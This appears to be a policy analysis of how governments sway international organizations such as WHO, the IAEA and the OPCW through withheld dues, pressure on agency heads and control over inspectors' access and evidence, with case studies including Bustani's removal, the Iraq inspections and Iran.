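WHO depends more heavily on earmarked gifts than the IAEA or ICAO does. In recent years, these gifts have supplied about three quarters of its income, and compulsory dues less than a fifth. The largest donors have included the United States, Germany and the Gates Foundation, which has no vote.

Earmarking changes what WHO does without anyone overruling the Assembly. David Stuckler and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2008 that WHO spent heavily on infectious diseases relative to their share of illness and death, and that voluntary funding was more skewed towards them than the regular budget. Donors did not necessarily distort WHO's aims, since many poor countries also wanted the money spent on infections. But a program that donors like can grow while one that members voted for lacks money. Donors can decide which questions WHO has the staff to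 study, even though they cannot easily make it say something false.

The best-known attempt to change a WHO policy by withholding dues came in the 1980s. In 1977 WHO published its first list of essential medicines, about 200 drugs that it thought every health system should have. Most were cheap and off patent. WHO then started a program to help poor countries buy from such lists, and American drug companies opposed it. In 1985 the United States withheld its contribution to WHO's regular budget, partly in protest against the program.

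WHO kept the policy. It still revises the list every two years, and most countries now have national lists. Some critics thought the program lost vigor after a new Director-General took over in 1988, so the pressure may have had some effect. But the drug dispute was only one reason for the missing money. In 1985 Congress also passed the Kassebaum amendment, which cut American dues across the UN system to 20 percent of each budget unless big payers got a larger say over spending, so WHO officials could not easily have told how much of the shortfall was due to the drug dispute.

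Withholding under the Kassebaum amendment changed how the UN sets its budget. In December 1986 the General Assembly agreed that its budget committee should try to decide by consensus, which in effect gave the United States and other large contributors a veto over the total and so changed many later decisions.

WHO's members have since tried to reduce its dependence on donors by raising their own dues. In 2022 they agreed to work towards dues equal to half of the 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31. They approved a first rise of 20 percent for 2024–25 and a second for 2026–27.

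The United States then gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. It had owed 22 percent of WHO's dues, so its departure more than canceled the second rise. If every other member pays 20 percent more, total dues are about 94 percent of what they were before (0.78 × 1.2 ≈ 0.94). The United States also left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. WHO lost even more in voluntary contributions, which had made up most of the roughly $1.3 billion the United States gave in 2022–23.

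WHO cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It also planned to lose about 2,400 of its roughly 9,400 posts by mid-2026, some through retirements. Dues now cover roughly a quarter of the core budget, a larger share than before mainly because the budget has shrunk.

The exit reduced what WHO could do, but it didn't give the United States more control over what WHO decided. In May 2025, after the Americans had stopped negotiating, the Assembly adopted a new pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. A threat to leave can give a government influence while other members hope to change its mind. Once it has left, they have little reason to make concessions except to bring it back.

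### How to tell leverage from neglect

The American arrears of 2026 could be an attempt to steer these organizations, or they could result from indifference and slow paperwork. Carlson and Tilemann call the late payments by the IAEA's two largest contributors "bullying", but don't identify anything either government demanded.

The most useful evidence that a payer controls an organization is a demand, especially one made before the payer stopped paying and met before it resumed. The United Nations comes closest to this pattern in 2026. The Trump administration paid it nothing in 2025 and demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for continued support, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). The administration paid $160 million in February 2026 and told Congress in August that it planned to pay another $850 million, about 17 percent of the debt.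 Some Republicans objected that this would reward the UN before it had done enough.

But one of the main demands was that the UN become smaller, and an organization without cash has to shrink whether or not it agrees. The UN did cut its budget and staff for 2026, as both explanations predict, so the cuts don't help us choose between them. Where the cuts fell would be better evidence. Cuts of about the same size in every program would suggest neglect, while leverage would be more likely if the programs the debtor disliked lost the most and the debtor then paid.

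How a payer treats other organizations also helps show whether its cuts were selective. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) points out that American money for the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which controls parasitic lampreys, continued at about its usual level into fiscal 2025, while many other organizations lost theirs. The United States was therefore choosing whom to fund, but it may not have meant to change anyone's behavior, because a government may simply stop paying for what it no longer values.

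Even that explanation fits the inspectorates poorly. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, but not from the IAEA, ICAO or the OPCW. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified two such agencies as directly advancing American security, even though they were short of American funding. A government that values an agency's work, attaches no public condition to its dues and then fails to pay them is more likely neglectful than calculating.

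Iran's long refusal of access is a much simpler explanation for the IAEA Board's decision in September 2026 than unpaid dues. The decision was in line with American policy, and the United States was late in paying. But China was also late, and it had voted against both of the Board's resolutions on Iran in 2025. If late payment bought influence over the Board's decisions on Iran, the two largest late payers were probably pushing it in opposite directions.

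A payer could still influence an organization without making public demands. In the model by Malis and colleagues, staff avoid proposals that a powerful member will probably oppose, even without threats. Similarly, officials could soften a passage in a report because a large payment was due the next week. To detect this, an investigator would need earlier drafts of reports to compare edits made shortly before a large payment with edits made at other times. Without those drafts, the lack of a public demand is only moderate evidence of neglect.

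### Loss of vote, reserves, caps and fees

The oldest remedy for unpaid dues is to take away the debtor's vote. Carlson and Tilemann think the IAEA's rule, which suspends a member's vote once it is two years behind, has so far been enough to deter long defaults. But the United States and China together account for 45 percent of the dues, so if both stayed just under two years behind, they could owe nearly nine tenths of a year's budget and still vote.

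In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine. American law forbids payments to any UN agency that does so, and the United States, whose share of the dues was 22 percent, stopped paying. It accepted the loss of its vote in 2013 and did not resume payment until it rejoined in 2023. UNESCO shrank but never reversed its decision. An American threat to stop paying over the same issue had worked at WHO in 1989, before the members voted. The difference suggests that a payer's threat is more useful before a vote, and that a cutoff required by law may have no influence afterward.

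Larger reserves would deal with lateness more directly. To survive a full year without 45 percent of its dues, the IAEA would need a reserve of about 5.4 months' spending, many times what the Working Capital Fund has held. The members that pay on time would have to provide most of it, in effect lending money to those that don't. A large reserve could also increase agency slack, because the secretariat could run for months without new money and ignore its members during that time.

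Better accounting rules help a little. The UN used to credit members for unspent money, even when it was unspent only because other members hadn't paid. The General Assembly eased this procedure in 2026, but *'UN risks going broke by August end'* (Louis, 2026) reported in July that officials still expected the UN to run out of cash within two months.

A cap on the largest share limits the damage one payer can do. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, the UN caps that share at 22 percent of its regular budget, which is what the United States pays, while the US share of peacekeeping is about 26 percent. Since the 1990s American law has limited peacekeeping payments to 25 percent, so unless Congress makes an exception, a debt builds up every year even if no one decides to withhold money.

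The UN's present ceiling on a member's share of the budget resulted from withholding. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered it from 25 percent after Congress made a lower share one of the conditions for paying old US debts. A much lower cap would protect an organization better, but other members would have to make up the difference. If the IAEA limited the United States and China to 10 percent each, the other members' share would rise from 55 to 80 percent, and their bills would go up by about 45 percent on average. Many of them would probably refuse or fall behind on their own payments.

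Fees can replace almost all of an organization's dues. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gets more than nine tenths of its income from inventors and companies that use its systems for filing patents and trademarks in many countries at once. Its yearly income is more than 400 million Swiss francs, of which US government dues make up a little over one million. Holding back 15 percent of those dues, as US law provides, costs WIPO less than 0.05 percent of its income.

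The United States has therefore had trouble using money to discipline WIPO. In 2012 American lawmakers protested when they learned that WIPO had sent computers to North Korea's patent office. A UN committee found no breach of sanctions, WIPO tightened its procedures, and in 2014 the members reappointed Francis Gurry, the Director General responsible. Heldt and colleagues also counted WIPO among the institutions showing slack. This is consistent with the idea that fees free a secretariat from governments, though the study did not test it.

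But fees did not remove governments' influence, because members still approve the budget, usually by consensus. In 2015 the United States objected that patent fees were subsidizing a treaty it had opposed, which covered regional product names such as those of cheeses and wines. It could block consensus without withholding dues, and the budget passed only after the treaty's members promised to deal with their deficit.

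Fees also make the organization depend on its customers. About three quarters of WIPO's income comes from the patent system, and developing countries have long complained that WIPO promotes patents more than their interests justify. In 2007 they won 45 recommendations meant to correct this. WIPO's customers at least want what it sells, whereas an inspectorate would have to charge companies for a service most of them would rather avoid. Fees on AI training would also disappear if a halt succeeded.

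## Can rules protect an organization's head and staff from governments?

A government can put financial pressure on a whole organization by withholding dues. If it wants different decisions, it can also target the official who makes them or help someone it favors get the job. The drafters of these organizations' charters expected this and gave officials several kinds of legal protection.

### What the protections consist of

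The simplest protection is a fixed term. The head of the OPCW serves four years, so in principle a government that dislikes a decision has to wait until the term ends to seek a replacement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows only one renewal, so a head in a second term has no need to seek votes for another. WHO and ICAO also limit their heads to two terms, which last five years at WHO and three at ICAO. The IAEA has no term limit, and Sigvard Eklund ran it for 20 years.

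A fixed term gives an organization's head little protection if members can end it whenever they like, so the grounds for removal matter too. WHO's contract with its head lets the Assembly end the appointment early for exceptionally grave reasons, after hearing that person. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't mention removal.

Staff also promise to respect the charters' ban on outside instructions. Immunity protects them from lawsuits and prosecution over their official acts, and only the organization can waive it. But the organization is immune too, so employees it treats badly can't sue it in an ordinary court. Most organizations therefore accept the authority of an administrative tribunal, a special court for employment disputes. The best known belongs to the International Labour Organization (ILO) and hears cases from staff of WHO, the IAEA, the OPCW and dozens of other bodies.

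These tribunals can award money much more easily than they can give people their jobs back. In 1952 and 1953, UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed American staff who had refused to tell US investigators whether they were communists. The UN's tribunal ruled in favor of eleven of them. The United States objected to paying, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had to honor the awards. The eleven received compensation but did not return to their UN jobs.

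### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. The members renewed his appointment by acclamation in 2000, a year before they had to, and his second term was due to run until 12 May 2005.

By early 2002 Bustani was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have obliged it to accept OPCW inspectors. The United States was then making its case for war over Iraq's supposed weapons. Bustani has said that Washington wanted him out because inspections would have weakened that case. American officials instead cited poor financial management, a lack of transparency, damage to staff morale and negligence, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign.

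Bustani refused to resign. On 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller board, and lost. It then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, had threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed.

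The two votes look like a defeat followed by a landslide, but the different voting rules explain most of the contrast.

| | Executive Council, 21 March | All members, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| For removal | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Support among those voting yes or no | 77% | 87% |
| Support among all taking part | 43% | 49% |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

The United States persuaded fewer than half of the governments present at each meeting, but the two meetings treated abstentions differently. In March, the Council needed two thirds of all its 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention helped Bustani as much as a vote against the motion. In April, the full membership needed two thirds of those voting yes or no, so an abstention did not help him. If the two rules had been swapped, the March motion would have passed and the April motion would have failed.

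The charge of mismanagement is hard to assess. Members who thought Bustani was a poor manager had an easy chance to replace him in 2000. The OPCW told the tribunal that some members already had doubts by then but kept him because they had no other candidate. Bustani replied that they had had a year to look for one, and that after his dismissal they found a successor in two months.

He also had to establish that he could appeal at all. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, which no employment tribunal could review. The judges rejected both arguments and ruled that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative act, even if the reasons are political. The ruling depended on his status as an employee, though *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, notes that the head of an organization is only partly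 an employee.

In July 2003 the tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal. The judges reasoned that if members could dismiss a head at their "unfettered discretion", officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after the accused had been able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had not been given that chance.

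Bustani received the pay he would have earned up to May 2005, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he meant to give to the OPCW's program for developing countries. He didn't ask for his job back, and by the time of the ruling Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held it for a year. The United States had invaded Iraq four months before the ruling, so whatever Bustani might have arranged there no longer mattered.

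The ruling did little to discourage the government behind the dismissal. The OPCW paid the damages out of dues from all its members, including the seven that had voted for Bustani. The American share of the €50,000 was about €11,000. The judges did not rule on whether the United States had threatened the budget, because the unfair procedure was enough to decide the case, though they wrote that members had "felt bound" to act at American insistence. The next head to face such a vote can cite the ruling, but a judgment in that head's favor would still come too late to affect the decisions the fight was about.

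### Why ElBaradei kept his post

Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, had less legal protection than Bustani when the United States tried to get rid of him. His second term was about to expire in 2005 and he needed a new vote to stay, whereas Bustani had three years left in his term.

The Bush administration opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, saying that heads of UN bodies should serve only two. It had also disliked his public doubts about Iraq's alleged nuclear program and thought him too soft on Iran. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had listened to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material to use against him. No rival had come forward when nominations closed at the end of that month. In June 2005 ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State,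 and the United States dropped its opposition. The agency's Board reappointed him by consensus, and four months later he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Political support seems to explain the difference much better than law does. In 2002 few governments wanted to quarrel with Washington to defend the head of a small agency. But the failure to find nuclear weapons in Iraq had vindicated ElBaradei, and Britain, France and Germany wanted the IAEA's help in their negotiations with Iran. The voting rule also favored him. A contested appointment needed two thirds of the Board, so the United States needed 12 of the 35 members to block him and apparently couldn't find them. Withholding money would also have hurt inspections that Washington valued.

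The Bustani affair may have made governments less willing to go along with a second attempt to oust a head, though nobody has shown this. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each difference between them contributed. But the cases do show that a head can lose the job with years left in a fixed term, and that a head who needs a new term can get one.

### Choosing the head

A powerful state has less need to remove a head if it can choose one it trusts. Appointments at the World Trade Organization need consensus. According to Third World Network, the United States opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala for the top post and dropped its objection only after Joe Biden's election in November 2020. She then declined to keep the sitting deputies. Two of them took a dispute over their termination benefits to the ILO's tribunal, which accepted that she could end their contracts to suit the organization's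 needs. Deputies evidently have much less job security than the law tries to give the head.

The best evidence of how a candidate and a great power deal with each other comes from American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010. Yukiya Amano of Japan had won the IAEA post in July 2009 after several ballots, with exactly the 23 votes he needed. In a cable that October, American diplomats reported that he had assured them he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. He had also warned them that he would need to make some concessions to developing countries. An earlier cable described the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking.

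The cables give the diplomats' version of what Amano told them, and diplomats like to report success. Amano had barely won the job, so he also had reason to flatter his main backer, and he may have told other governments something similar. He took a harder tone on Iran than ElBaradei had. But after President Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, Amano's agency kept reporting for a year that Iran was staying within the deal's limits, which was awkward for Washington. The cables are good evidence that the United States wanted a sympathetic head and thought it had one, but much weaker evidence that it could dictate his findings.

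The legal protections do little to prevent this kind of influence. Amano had a fixed term and a duty to take no instructions, but if he already agreed with the United States, he could do what it wanted without breaking either rule.

### A serving head who wants another job

Term limits are meant to free a head from having to please the governments that vote on reappointment, but they also lead the head to look for another job. In November 2025 Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, for UN Secretary-General, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina nominates Grossi for UN Secretary General role*. He needs nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, all of which have nuclear weapons and a stake in what his inspectors report.

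The UN General Assembly had asked candidates with jobs in the UN system to consider suspending their work during the campaign. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, a rival candidate, temporarily stepped down as head of UNCTAD, according to PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026). Grossi stayed in his job, replying that the resolution only obliged him to consider the question, that he had done so, and that his responsibilities required him to continue.

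In PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026), a former senior UN official described how Grossi's candidacy could influence his work at the IAEA, which monitors safety at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. If something happened there and Russia told Grossi to back off, he would know that it could veto his candidacy. An acting head who wasn't campaigning could be firmer. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, expected Grossi to avoid angering the United States as well. But Sam Daws, who once worked in the Secretary-General's office, judged Grossi's record quite neutral and steady.

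Grossi's remarks on Iran show how hard it is to tell whether a head's ambitions are influencing his decisions. In January 2026 he said that Iran's refusal to account for its enriched uranium might force him to declare it in non-compliance. He was holding back out of "diplomatic prudence" and said he could not ignore talks led by an American envoy, according to The Times of Israel's *Standoff with Iran over nuclear inspections cannot last forever, says IAEA chief*. A candidate for UN Secretary-General who needed American support would have said this, but so would a cautious head with no ambitions who feared that an early declaration would wreck the talks and lead to another war. *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (Vilches Arguello, 2025) reports that Iran opposes his candidacy and complains that he never condemned the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025.

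A rule forcing him out during the campaign would have drawbacks too. Two legal scholars argue in Verfassungsblog's *Campaigning From Within* (2026) that it is unrealistic for someone this senior to suspend work, because governments need to deal with the person in charge. They would instead ask candidates to keep the two roles apart, and ask those who lose to discuss with the winner whether they can stay in their present job. This approach depends mostly on the candidate's own restraint. The scholars also warn that, to protect the campaign, a candidate may play down the organization's failures.

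Grossi's campaign has not worked so far. In the Council's tenth informal vote, on 30 November 2026, eight members voted against him, including three of the five permanent members, while the other two backed him (Diario Panorama's *Rafael Grossi sigue en carrera por la ONU*). Grynspan led with 11 votes in favor and 4 against. But two permanent members opposed her too (Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026)), so she could not win either. The present Secretary-General's term ends on 31 December, and the UN Charter has no automatic procedure if the Council still can't agree (Perfil's *Bloqueo en Naciones Unidas* (2026)). If Grossi loses, he will still have about a year left in his IAEA term, during which he will have to deal with the governments that rejected him.

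### Posts that go to one country

During this campaign, Grossi chose a Russian official for one of the IAEA's most senior posts. On 16 November 2026 he told the Board that he wanted Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostekhnadzor, as deputy director general for nuclear energy. Rostekhnadzor has issued Russian operating licenses for three of the six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia plant. Ukraine, which had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 over Russia's efforts to legitimize its seizure of the plant, demanded that Grossi reverse the appointment. The European Union also objected.

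Grossi replied that he was appointing a person and not a country. But the post has gone to Russians for years. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) explains that Mikhail Chudakov, also a Russian, held it from February 2015 until the agency suspended him in September 2026 over a book he had published under a pseudonym. The note to the Board also proposed an American as deputy for management, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). Similar customs exist elsewhere. An American has always led the World Bank and a European the IMF, and French officials have run UN peacekeeping since 1997.

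Ukraine's foreign minister linked the choice to Grossi's campaign, and Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, told Digges that some experts suspected a deal. Grossi had an obvious motive, because Russia can veto him and had publicly criticized him. But Russia held the post long before he was a candidate, so custom alone could explain the choice. The votes reveal little about whether there was a deal, because the ballots do not identify countries. Three permanent members still opposed him two weeks after the note went out, so any deal had not yet secured him the job.

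The rules meant to keep governments out of staffing made it harder to block Ferapontov's appointment. Grossi, as Director General, appoints the staff, and he offered the Board only an informal briefing. The power to appoint lets a head resist a government that pushes its favorite, but it also lets a head who wants something from a government give it a post, even if that outrages other members. The appointment will probably do limited damage to inspections, because Ferapontov's department mainly supports nuclear power programs and is not in charge of safeguards. He is due in Vienna in early 2027.

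Governments can also lend officials to an organization and keep paying them. The IAEA relies on such "cost-free experts" for some of its specialized work. The lending government usually controls these officials' careers afterwards. The Soviet Union took this furthest by letting its citizens work for the UN only on loan. In 1983 one of them, Vladimir Yakimetz, sought asylum in the United States. The UN let his contract lapse at the end of the year, although his supervisors had praised his work, and he lost his appeal to its tribunal.

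### Taiwan and ICAO's Chinese secretary-general

Critics often cite Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO as a case of an official serving her own country. Fang Liu of China was ICAO's Secretary General from August 2015 to July 2021. Taiwan had attended the 2013 Assembly as a guest, but ICAO did not invite it to the next one, in 2016. Taiwan manages airspace that the region's air traffic passes through, so its absence harms safety in practice.

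The comparison with WHO is useful because Margaret Chan, its head from 2007 to 2017, was also China's nominee.

| Meetings | Head of the organization | Governing party in Taiwan | Was Taiwan there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, 2013 | Raymond Benjamin (France) | Kuomintang | Yes, as a guest |
| ICAO, 2016 and 2019 | Fang Liu (China) | Democratic Progressive Party | No |
| ICAO, 2022 and 2025 | Juan Carlos Salazar (Colombia) | Democratic Progressive Party | No |
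| WHO, 2009 to 2015 | Margaret Chan (China) | Kuomintang | Yes, as an observer |
| WHO, 2017 | Margaret Chan (China) | Democratic Progressive Party | No |
| WHO, 2018 to 2025 | Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus (Ethiopia) | Democratic Progressive Party | No |

Taiwan attended eight WHO assemblies under Chan. The last was in May 2016, days after the Democratic Progressive Party took office, but the invitation had gone out before the change of government. Beijing tolerated Taiwan's presence while the Kuomintang governed. The Kuomintang accepts a version of the idea that there is one China, which the Democratic Progressive Party does not. Taiwan's access has therefore followed relations between Beijing and Taipei far more closely than the nationality of WHO's head.

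The members' own decisions also suggest that a different secretary-general would probably not have changed Taiwan's exclusion in 2016. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing, and ICAO's Council followed within weeks. Taiwan was then absent for four decades under secretaries-general from countries other than China. The 2013 invitation came from the Council's president, a Mexican, not from the secretariat. WHO's members have repeatedly declined even to debate inviting Taiwan back. ICAO's members took no comparable vote in 2016, so Liu may have had some room to encourage or discourage an invitation.

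Her secretariat did control how it treated critics. In January 2020, as COVID-19 spread, ICAO's communications staff blocked Twitter users who complained about Taiwan's exclusion. They seem to have defended a member's position more zealously than their job required, although staff under any secretary-general might have reacted the same way.

### Does nationality change decisions?

Statistical studies find that officials' nationality matters where they control money or votes. The clearest result comes from the European Union, whose commissioners formally promise not to take instructions from any government. In 2018 the economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider studied the commissioner for agriculture, who controls an unusually large fund. They found that a country's share of the whole EU budget was about one percentage point higher, or some €850 million a year, when one of its nationals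 held the job than in other years. These countries' shares had not been rising before their commissioner took over, which makes it more likely that the commissioner caused the increase.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary staff. Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee reported in 2005 that countries with more of their nationals among the IMF's professional staff got larger and more frequent loans. They controlled for economic conditions, but a country that often deals with the IMF may also send more of its economists to work there, so the staff may not have caused the lending.

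Judges are a better test of formal protection, because few officials are as hard to remove. A judge of the International Court of Justice serves nine years and can be removed only if all the other judges agree. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that when a judge's own country was a party to a case, the judge voted for it about nine times in ten, far more often than other judges did. Governments put forward candidates they expect to be sympathetic, and judges may hope for another term. Judges may also be sincerely loyal to their country, which protection from dismissal does not change.

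An agriculture commissioner has wide discretion over money, while an inspector measures uranium in a team, and colleagues from other countries can check the result. Nationality therefore probably affects inspection findings less, but no study seems to have measured this.

### Evidence that would settle it

The known cases are a poor sample because heads who quietly give way or resign don't appear in the record. A researcher would need a list of all attempts by governments to remove or block the head of an organization, including private requests to leave, and could then compare heads who faced similar pressure under different rules. If formal protection matters, heads should stay in office more often where removal requires two thirds of all members than where it requires two thirds of those voting.

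A head can stay in office by deferring to governments, so a second test should look at what heads decide. At the OPCW, a head needs members' votes to get a second term but can't seek a third. If term limits make heads more independent, second-term reports should be more critical of powerful members than first-term reports based on similar evidence. The comparison would have to account for heads who are looking for their next job, and for powerful states that block a second term for heads who displease them. The OPCW has had only five heads since 1997, so the study would also have to pool data from many organizations.

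Staff are easier to study than heads because there are more of them. An inspectorate could assign inspectors to sites at random, keep their first drafts, and compare what inspectors from rival and allied countries wrote about the same kind of site.

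## Can technical findings stay independent when states control access and information?

Even an inspector with complete job security can report only on what she can see. Her evidence usually comes from the government under suspicion or from that government's enemies, and other governments decide how to respond to her report.

### The stages of a finding

Suppose the IAEA suspects that a country has hidden some uranium. Inspectors first have to get into the country. They take samples, check records and compare both with whatever other countries' intelligence services have passed on. The secretariat works out what the evidence shows, the Board votes on that finding, and others decide on any penalty.

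| Stage | Who controls it | How someone can bend it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The inspected state | Refuse entry, clean up a site first, reject experienced inspectors |
| Evidence | Inspectors, the inspected state, foreign intelligence services | Hide or forge records, pass on only what suits |
| Assessment | The secretariat | Soften or harden the wording, leave things out |
| Vote | Governments on the Board | Vote with allies whatever the evidence, delay |
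| Enforcement | The Security Council, or governments acting alone | Block any penalty, or go far beyond what the finding supports |

Some of this control is legal. Iran's safeguards agreement lets it reject individual inspectors, and Iran defended that power as a sovereign right in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Physical evidence is the best protected from political pressure. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths that pick up particles too small to see. The agency then sends coded samples to laboratories in several countries without telling them where the samples came from. If a government pressured one laboratory into changing its result, that result would differ from the others.

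Access has no such protection, and it determines how much a clean report is worth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state is running a secret program at one of its 22 sites, each equally likely, and that inspectors who visit the right site will notice nine times in ten. If they visit a share *a* of the sites and find nothing, the remaining chance of a secret program is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.9*a*) / (1 − 0.18*a*)

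| Sites visited | Chance of a secret program if inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|
| 22 | 2% |
| 11 | 12% |
| 1 | 19% |

Even these figures are too optimistic if the state chooses which sites to open, because it will open those without violations. The same arithmetic would apply to inspectors counting AI chips in data centers.

### American spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. Iraq hid documents and moved material ahead of inspections, so UNSCOM turned to governments that had better information. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. From 1996, a team under Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, also listened to Iraqi security units' radio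 communications to learn how they were hiding things.

Ritter's eavesdropping served UNSCOM's mandate, but the United States also used the inspections for its own purposes. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence services had hidden equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. They used it for almost three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM was vulnerable to this because governments lent it most of its staff and paid their salaries.

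By then UNSCOM had left Iraq. In December 1998 its head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The inspectors withdrew, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The military analyst William Arkin found that many of the targets belonged to Saddam Hussein's guards and security services and had no direct link to weapons. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. It now had good evidence for part of the charge, and it never let UNSCOM back in.

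UNSCOM's technical work still held up well. It supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 it got Iraq to admit producing biological weapons agents. There is little sign that the spying changed what inspectors reported, but it did help end the inspections. For almost four years afterward, governments had to guess what Iraq was doing.

UNSCOM's replacement, UNMOVIC, employed its own inspectors and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, the former IAEA chief Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them anything in return. This rule made it harder for governments to use inspectors as spies, but they could still send false tips.

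### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

American officials claimed in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for enriching uranium, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger. Inspectors returned that November. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that day that his staff had found no evidence of a revived program. The tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq maintained, and the Niger documents were forgeries, including a letter dated 2000 that bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

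The IAEA waited weeks for the United States to hand over the Niger documents, and its experts then quickly discredited them, largely from public information. A secretariat can't do this unless it sees the original secret evidence rather than only a summary.

The IAEA had contradicted the United States, its largest contributor, on a matter Washington cared about intensely. In Randall Stone's account of informal governance, a great power takes control of an organization at such moments, but the United States did not control this finding. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that he thought ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began four days later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq's nuclear program had ended in 1991.

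The IAEA's finding may have had some effect in the Security Council. The United States and Britain wanted a second resolution to authorize the war but gave up because they lacked support. Undecided members probably found it easier to refuse because the inspectors had turned up so little, though France was also threatening a veto. In early March the *Observer* published a leaked memo in which an American intelligence official asked Britain to help eavesdrop on the undecided members' delegations. The two governments went to war anyway, without the Council's approval.

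Blix could not be as definite as ElBaradei. An enrichment plant is large and leaves traces, so its absence is much easier to demonstrate than the absence of old shells. Iraq claimed to have destroyed large stocks of chemical and biological weapons in 1991 but had kept poor records, so Blix reported the stocks as unaccounted for. This was accurate, but supporters of the war could treat it as evidence that the weapons still existed. The Iraq Survey Group later found no such stocks.

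### What the IAEA reported about Iran

The dispute with Iran also began with material that inspectors could not account for. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) records that in November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear work. Governments therefore chose the assessment's subject and timing, but not its conclusions.

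The secretariat delivered its assessment on 31 May 2025. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear program until the early 2000s and had since cleaned up sites and failed to give credible answers. He could not assure the Board that Iran's program was entirely peaceful, and he was seriously concerned about its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. But the secretariat also reported "no credible indications" of a continuing undeclared program, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

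Iran replied that the assessment rested on forgeries from Israel, a declared enemy that had sabotaged its facilities and assassinated its scientists. It also argued that the agency was reopening questions the Board had closed in 2015. The origin of the evidence is a reasonable concern, since the IAEA holds a complete copy of a nuclear archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018. But inspectors also found man-made uranium particles at three of the four sites under investigation, which is physical evidence independent of the Israeli documents. Iran blamed the particles on sabotage.

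The evidence is weaker at the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian. Iran had razed it so thoroughly by early 2004 that inspectors could take no useful samples (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*), so the secretariat's conclusions about it presumably depend more on documents. Albright and his co-authors thought the assessment too narrow because it left out most of the other sites in the archive. They also highlighted a finding that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA papers, including questions that inspectors planned to ask, which could allow it to prepare both its answers and the sites in advance.

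### The vote, the strikes and the loss of access

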